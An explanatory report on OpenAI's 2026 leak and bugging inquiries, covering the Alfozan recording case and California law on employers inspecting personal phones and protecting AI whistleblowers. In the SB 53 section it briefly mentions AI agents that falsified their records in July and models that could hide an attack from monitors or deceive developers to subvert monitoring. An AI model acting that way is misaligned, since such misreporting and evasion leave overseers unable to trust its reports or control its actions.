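The suspicion of espionage comes mainly from a memo prosecutors filed later to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors allege that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and repeatedly tried to recruit him. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Investigators also cited a note entitled "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment, and a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia booked for 12 October, when he was due to begin parental leave.

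These facts could mean that Alfozan was collecting secrets for his next employer, or that he was planning to move his family home for a job. A planned move would explain the apartment, the ticket and most of the messages, though not a recorder.

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse was troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay whatever bail the court set. On 24 November, he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan would put up half, and three long-term friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

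Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Tse was deciding on bail, so his remark does not clear Alfozan of the recording charge.

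Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke Alfozan's release. They say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), a local outlet's summary of the court records, reports these details and his lawyer's statement that he is complying with the terms of his release. If prosecutors can prove the transcripts are his, it will be hard to argue that the recorder was never meant to capture anything. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that he was free on bond on 3 December, when the court was due to hear the request.

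### Whether the bug could explain the phone inspections

OpenAI inspected employees' phones before it found a recorder in its executives' meeting room, so the discovery could not have prompted the inspections.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21–23 September | OpenAI's security staff inspect the three researchers' phones |
| About 28 September | Someone installs the recorder, by OpenAI's reckoning |
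| 28–30 September, probably the 30th | OpenAI dismisses the three researchers |
| About 30 September | OpenAI staff find the recorder |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests Alfozan |
| 13 October | The court unseals the complaint |

The dismissals came before the arrest, not after it as Free Press Journal says. The arrest was on 9 October, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that day that the company had fired the three the week before. The Journal's article about their phones came after the arrest.

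KQED and Focal News also wrongly date the planting of the recorder to 5 October. A caption in KQED's article says that footage shows Alfozan planting it that day, but OpenAI installed the camera only after finding the device, so the footage must show the later visit. Even the mistaken date is after the inspections.

The recorder could explain the inspections only if OpenAI had suspected something before it found the device. Some of the alleged recordings may be older than 28 September, and prosecutors say Alfozan last edited his "Riyadh tasks" note on 13 September, but neither point shows that OpenAI knew about him then. OpenAI says its inquiry began with the discovery of the device, and The Information's article already explains a leak inquiry in September.

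The discovery could still have influenced the dismissals, because both may have happened on 30 September. If staff found the recorder that morning, executives might have become less forgiving of security breaches by the time the 2 p.m. meetings began. They would probably also have been less sure that they knew every way information was leaving the building. No published account says that the people deciding on the dismissals knew about the device, and nobody has connected Alfozan's alleged recordings with The Information's article.

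### Comparing the three inquiries

| | Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Alfozan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What OpenAI or prosecutors suspected** | Leaking information | Passing model designs to an outside researcher; Wang also opened an executive's email | Secretly recording executives' meetings |
| **What investigators searched** | Aschenbrenner's messages and documents from his time at OpenAI, by his account | The researchers' personal phones, according to the Journal | A bag he left at the office; investigators also cite his WhatsApp messages and a note |
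| **What evidence is public** | Mostly Aschenbrenner's description of one document | OpenAI's general statements and unnamed sources | A criminal complaint, photographs and court filings |
| **What the accused reply** | Aschenbrenner says the document was harmless | They deny leaking and say they followed the norms of the time | His lawyers dispute the espionage theory and asked the public to withhold judgment |

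The phone inspections are the most unusual part of the 2026 inquiry. Aschenbrenner's description sounds like a search of company accounts, which an employer controls and can usually read without the employee's help. The phones belonged to the researchers, who had to unlock them before OpenAI could inspect them. Alfozan's bag was also personal property, but he had left it unattended in an office where staff had just found a hidden recorder. Opening it could have been a sensible precaution even if nobody suspected him.

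There is more public evidence against Alfozan than against the researchers mostly because he was prosecuted and they were fired. Prosecutors have to set out their grounds to a judge before they can hold someone, and the government published much of what the public now knows about him. An employer that fires someone has no similar duty to publish its grounds. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had a strong case against Alfozan and a weak one against the researchers.

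The bail dispute is still a useful guide to how much messages can prove. Prosecutors could quote what the Saudi royal wrote to Alfozan in May 2026, but the judge did not find espionage in the evidence before him. The messages showed contact, a job offer and some enthusiasm for Saudi Arabia, but no transfer of secrets. OpenAI likewise has to show that the researchers' Signal chats reveal a transfer of secrets and not only contact.

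### How far three cases can show a pattern

Five of the six people in these cases had worked on AI safety. That proportion may reflect which dismissals become public, so it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI singles out safety researchers. Safety researchers often have public profiles and friends at other organisations, and newspapers are much more likely to report their departure than that of an engineer dismissed for taking a spreadsheet home.

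Uneven press coverage could greatly exaggerate safety researchers' share of these firings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had fired 30 people for mishandling information since 2024, and five of them had worked on safety. If reporters learned about all five but only one of the other 25, safety researchers would make up five-sixths of the known cases but only one-sixth of the actual ones. To find out whether OpenAI treats them differently, an outsider would need the full list of inquiries, including those that ended with a warning or no action.

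OpenAI also fired Alfozan, who was not a safety campaigner. But almost any company would dismiss an employee it believed had bugged its executives, so his case does not provide the missing comparison.

The 2024 case shows that OpenAI was willing to dismiss a researcher over material shared with outside researchers more than two years before Astra, so neither the July 2026 attack nor the argument over looped models is needed to explain why it would do so again. Aschenbrenner had criticised OpenAI's security to the board, so his dismissal could equally reflect consistent enforcement of strict confidentiality rules or the use of those rules against critics.

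## Whether an employer in California may ask to see a personal phone

California generally forbids employers to ask to see their employees' private messages. The ban has an exception for misconduct investigations, but whether OpenAI's leak inquiry qualified depends on details of the September meetings that nobody has published. Whistleblower law gives the researchers less protection, because it mainly covers people who report to the authorities or to their own managers, and Greenblatt was neither an authority nor their manager.

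### Where the researchers worked

The state's whistleblower law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Whether a contract falls under California law is also a question for the rest of the state's Labor Code.

The analysis below assumes that California law covers Korbak, Balesni and Wang, though the evidence is clearest for Korbak. MATS's *Tomek Korbak*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff and gives the San Francisco Bay Area as the location. Balesni and Wang both came to OpenAI from organisations with headquarters in London, where OpenAI also has an office. The Journal's description of simultaneous meetings and an escort out of the building suggests that all three were in one place, but doesn't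 show which city. If Balesni or Wang had a British contract, British employment and data protection law would probably apply instead.

### The ban in section 980

In 2012 California's legislators were worried about employers who asked job applicants for their Facebook passwords. In the best-known case, Maryland's prison service had asked would-be guards for theirs, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2012). The resulting bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012), became section 980 of the Labor Code. Its definition of "social media" includes email, photographs and "instant and text messages", so it covers Signal chats.

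An employer may not "require or request" that an employee do any of the following:

- disclose a username or password for the purpose of accessing personal social media;
- access personal social media in the employer's presence;
- divulge any personal social media, unless the exception for investigations applies.

A request alone breaks the rule, so the researchers would not have to show that anyone ordered them to cooperate. The Journal's account most closely fits the ban on access in the employer's presence, because the security staff reportedly asked the three to show their Signal chats during the meetings.

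It is less clear whether an employer may ask an employee to unlock the phone. Someone who types in their own passcode has not disclosed it, and OpenAI could argue that a phone's passcode is not a password for Signal. But section 980 expressly lets employers ask for passwords to devices they have issued, and legislators would have had little reason to write that permission if they thought the ban could never apply to a device password.

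The section does not define "personal", which could be a problem for Korbak. He says that talking to METR was his job, but arguing that his chats with Greenblatt were work makes it easier for OpenAI to reply that they were company business on a private phone. His best answer is that the account was still his own, and that opening Signal also exposes the names of everyone else he writes to.

### The exception for investigations

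Section 980 preserves an employer's "existing rights and obligations" to ask an employee for personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. Leaking a confidential design is plainly misconduct, so OpenAI has a good argument that its inquiry was an investigation of alleged misconduct.

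The current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980*, bars employers from asking employees to "divulge" messages or to open an account in the employer's presence. Only the first ban refers to the exception, and the exception itself mentions only divulging. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have asked Korbak to send it his conversation with Greenblatt, but not to open Signal while its staff watched.

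Employers read the exception more broadly. It begins "Nothing in this section", which could mean that it overrides every part of the ban. *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, guidance from the California Chamber of Commerce, tells employers that in an investigation they can require an employee to "access, log in, or divulge". Saying that employers can require this also goes beyond the text of the exception, which preserves a right to request and does not mention requiring anything.

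The strict reading fits the wording better, since it explains why legislators put the cross-reference in one place and left it out of another. It also makes some practical sense, because an employee who sends screenshots can pick out the relevant messages, while one who opens the app in front of an investigator reveals the whole list of chats. The Assembly's analysis repeats the exception in almost the same words and describes it as a clarification that the Senate added, so it does not settle the matter.

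| Element of section 980 | What the press has reported | Missing fact that could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The material was personal social media | The chats were on Signal, on the researchers' own phones | Whether the chats were about work, and whether staff opened anything else |
| OpenAI asked for access or disclosure | Staff asked for the phones to be unlocked, then for the chats | The exact words, and who held the phones |
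| OpenAI reasonably believed the chats were relevant | It suspected a leak through Greenblatt | What it knew about each researcher before the meetings |
| OpenAI used the chats only for the investigation | It dismissed the three about a week later | Who saw the messages, and whether any copies went elsewhere |

Relevance depends on what OpenAI knew about each person when it made the request, so finding Greenblatt's name on a phone could not justify the search that found it. OpenAI already knew of Korbak's contact with Greenblatt through METR's investigation. The company's case is weakest for Wang. The only reported reason to suspect her is that she opened an executive's email, which OpenAI could investigate better through its own mail logs than through her Signal account.

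Even if the inspection clearly violated section 980, the researchers might have little legal recourse. The section forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses an unlawful request, but all three reportedly complied. It sets no fine of its own, and under the bill that created it, the Labor Commissioner, the state's main enforcer of employment law, does not have to investigate violations. *California Joins Maryland and Illinois in Restricting Employers' Access*, a note by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, presumes that employees can go straight to court instead.

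### The constitutional right to privacy

The exception in section 980 preserves rights that employers already had but does not create a right to inspect phones. OpenAI would still have to respect the privacy clause that voters added to the California constitution in 1972. That clause binds private companies as well as the government, while the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restrains only the government.

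The Supreme Court of California set out how to apply the state constitution's right to privacy in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994). Stanford University athletes challenged a drug-testing programme in which a monitor watched them urinate. The court held that a person claiming an invasion of privacy must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that interest. The defendant can still win by showing that the intrusion served a legitimate competing interest. The claimant can answer that a feasible, effective alternative would have intruded less.

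The athletes lost. They had received notice of the tests at the start of the season and signed consent forms, and the court thought competitive sport already involved close scrutiny of their bodies.

Private messages would easily meet the first requirement. The researchers' expectation of privacy would depend largely on whether OpenAI had ever warned employees that it might inspect their personal phones. No such warning has come to light. How serious the invasion was depends on how much the security staff looked at. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a residential home for abused children had hidden a camera in an office that two employees shared, hoping to catch someone who was viewing pornography on its computers at night. The Supreme Court of California ruled for the home because the surveillance was "drastically limited" and the home had strong reasons for it. Security staff could rely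 on that decision if they read one chat with Greenblatt, but it would help them much less if they scrolled through a researcher's photographs and family conversations.

OpenAI had a substantial competing interest because it was looking for the source of a leak about its most important product. The researchers could reply that it had less intrusive ways to look, such as letting their lawyers run the searches, as Uber had done with Levandowski's laptops. The company's best response would be that lawyers might take two weeks to agree on search terms, and by then the disappearing messages could be gone. But a researcher could have taken screenshots of one conversation on the spot, which would have saved those messages in time without giving the company access to the rest of the phone.

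### Consent when a job is at stake

OpenAI would presumably also argue that the three researchers agreed to unlock their phones. In *Hill*, an athlete who refused a test could not compete, but the court still regarded the consent as voluntary because college sport was not "an economic necessity". That reasoning is hard to apply to a salaried job, and the court expressly declined to decide on drug testing by employers.

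In *Kraslawsky v. Upper Deck Co* (1997), a California appeals court considered the case of Janet Kraslawsky, an executive secretary whom a maker of sports trading cards had fired for refusing a urine test. She had signed a form accepting tests when the company had reasonable cause to think an employee was intoxicated. Two managers said she had been slumped at her desk or slurring her words, which she denied. The court sent her privacy claim to a jury. It held that her consent to tests based on suspicion did not cover random tests, so it mattered whether the company really had cause to suspect her. It also treated consent as one factor to weigh, not a complete defence.

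About a week before the test, Kraslawsky had objected when one of those managers announced an end to overtime pay for secretaries. The judges thought a jury could consider this in deciding whether the test was a pretext. Korbak and Wang could similarly point to their critical posts in September. Their position would be weaker in one respect, since Kraslawsky refused the test and they apparently did not refuse the inspection. The judges also said employers need "wide leeway" in acting on a reasonable suspicion.

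Consent can be coerced even when nobody makes a threat. The California Assembly's 2012 analysis discusses Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group, a New Jersey case in which a manager asked an employee for the password to a private MySpace group where staff complained about work. She conceded that nobody had threatened her but said she felt she had to hand it over, and the jury found that her consent was coerced. The case did not involve California's constitution, but a researcher who unlocked a phone because the security team had called a meeting could make a similar claim to a jury. An explicit threat of dismissal would strengthen that claim.

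The California lawyers Pease and Starkman reviewed the law on employers and personal phones in *Deflategate and the California workplace* (2017) and found no case law on whether a company could fire someone for refusing to turn over data from a private phone. They thought a court would consider the strength of the employer's suspicion and the manner and scope of the search. They also cite a 2013 decision in which a federal court in New York refused to make an employee surrender a phone before any lawsuit had begun, because a general worry that the employee might destroy evidence was not enough. OpenAI might therefore have struggled to get a court order for the phones in September, which would make the researchers' cooperation more valuable to it.

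### Why it matters who owns the device

The researchers would have had a much weaker case if the security staff had found the messages on company equipment. In *TBG Ins. Services Corp. v. Superior Court (Zieminski)* (2002), an insurance executive sued over his dismissal. His employer had supplied a computer for his home, and he had agreed in writing that the company could monitor it. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his personal use of that computer.

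The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), a case about text messages on a pager that a California city had issued to an employee. The court upheld the search because the city had a legitimate work-related purpose and searched no further than it needed to. CalChamber's *Court Sides with Employers on Search of Text Messages* notes that the court thought such a search would also be "reasonable and normal in the private-employer context". OpenAI could quote that remark, but the employer in Quon owned the pager.

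The line between personal and company devices is less clear in practice. Signal has a desktop version, and a researcher who had installed it on a work laptop would have copied the chats onto OpenAI's property. Many companies also require employees to accept security conditions to read work email on their own phones. If the three had signed a policy that allowed inspections, OpenAI's position would be closer to that of the employer in TBG. A policy that only allowed the company to erase its own email from a lost phone would not help OpenAI much.

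### At-will employment and its limits

An illegal search would not automatically make the dismissals illegal. Employment in California is "at will" unless the parties agree otherwise, so a company can end it at any time without showing good cause. OpenAI's failure to name the policy the researchers broke may be unfair, but it is not in itself unlawful.

The company still may not fire someone for a reason the law forbids. Courts allow wrongful discharge claims when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. Kraslawsky made such a claim, and the judges revived it, although they noted in passing that courts had disagreed over whether a breach of the constitutional privacy right counts as such a violation. Whistleblower and labour laws add more specific protections.

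| Law | Whom it protects | For telling whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Government bodies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | What they reasonably believe to be a violation of law |
| SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of California's frontier AI law |
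| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Mainly co-workers, sometimes outsiders | Pay, hours, working conditions and other shared concerns as employees |

### Whether SB 53 protects talking to an outside researcher

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI systems, has been in force since January 2026 and seems at first to fit the case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Its definition of a covered employee is vague, but LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. In January, OpenAI was the only company LawAI could identify as a "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties.

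But section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects reports only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. METR is not a government body and had no authority over OpenAI's staff, and Greenblatt did not work for the company. Journalists are not on the list either. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as covering employees who "warn the public", but the law's text contains no such protection. LawAI found no explicit protection for public disclosure, even in an emergency, and none for outside evaluators who suffer retaliation themselves.

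SB 53 therefore does not protect a disclosure to Greenblatt.

If Balesni had told a manager or a board member that an unmonitorable model posed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect him, but the danger would have to meet the law's definition. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. LawAI also lists evading its developer's control. A warning that a particular model could hide an attack from its monitors would come closer to meeting the definition than a general worry that chains of thought are becoming harder to read, which might fall short.

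An employee could also report that OpenAI had broken SB 53, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or by failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents that falsified their records in July met that definition. None of the three has publicly claimed to have reported such a violation.

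The law's rule on proof would help a researcher who had made a protected report. The researcher would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. To do that, it would have to give the court much of the evidence it has kept private. The direct penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000, though an employee could also sue for damages.

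### Protection for employees acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It can also cover appeals to people outside the company. Pease and Starkman suggest it might prevent an employer from searching a phone that contains such conversations.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* was a joint effort, but it was about how fast the industry should develop AI. To bring it under section 7, the researchers would have to connect it with their interests as employees. A group chat about whether OpenAI punished staff for raising concerns would fit section 7 better than one about the depth of Astra. Wang and Balesni might face a further obstacle, because the Act excludes supervisors. Wang co-led a programme and Balesni managed a project, but their titles don't establish whether they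 had the power to direct or discipline other employees.

### OpenAI's trade secrets

OpenAI had a legal reason as well as a commercial one to investigate leaks. Under both California and federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not generally know it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that ignored leaks could find it harder to convince a court later that it had taken such measures.

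Reasonable measures usually mean confidentiality agreements, limits on who can open a file, and records of who opened it. The law does not require a company to inspect personal phones, and the need for secrecy does not override section 980 or the constitution. In a privacy case, a court would weigh that need as part of OpenAI's competing interest.

A company can share a trade secret without always losing legal protection for it. Because METR had agreed to redactions, OpenAI could still claim the removed passages as secrets. OpenAI would have a stronger complaint if a researcher had described Astra's loop to Greenblatt without such an agreement. Once The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, that general fact was no longer secret, though the number of loops and the method of training them could still be.

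Federal trade-secret law gives whistleblowers immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to an AI safety researcher at another organisation. A worried employee could therefore take Astra's design to a lawyer with much less legal risk than to Greenblatt, even though Greenblatt would understand it better.

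### Lawsuits, complaints and bills

No lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang over their dismissals had become public by early December 2026. The press had also reported no trade-secret suit by OpenAI against them and no official inquiry into the phone inspections. A complaint to a state agency may not become public, so the lack of news about one is weak evidence that none was filed.

It is also early to expect a legal claim from the three OpenAI researchers. They have until about the end of March 2027 to bring a charge under the National Labor Relations Act, which sets a six-month limit, and longer to bring most claims in California's courts. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported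 his lawsuit in a California state court in June 2026, about nine months after the firing. Kim says he complained repeatedly to his supervisor, and California's whistleblower laws cover complaints of that kind.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill offering wider protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect people who report AI dangers or security flaws to federal officials, to Congress or within their own company, so it would not cover a Signal chat with an outside researcher either. In January, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a note from a California legal publisher, described federal AI proposals as stalled.
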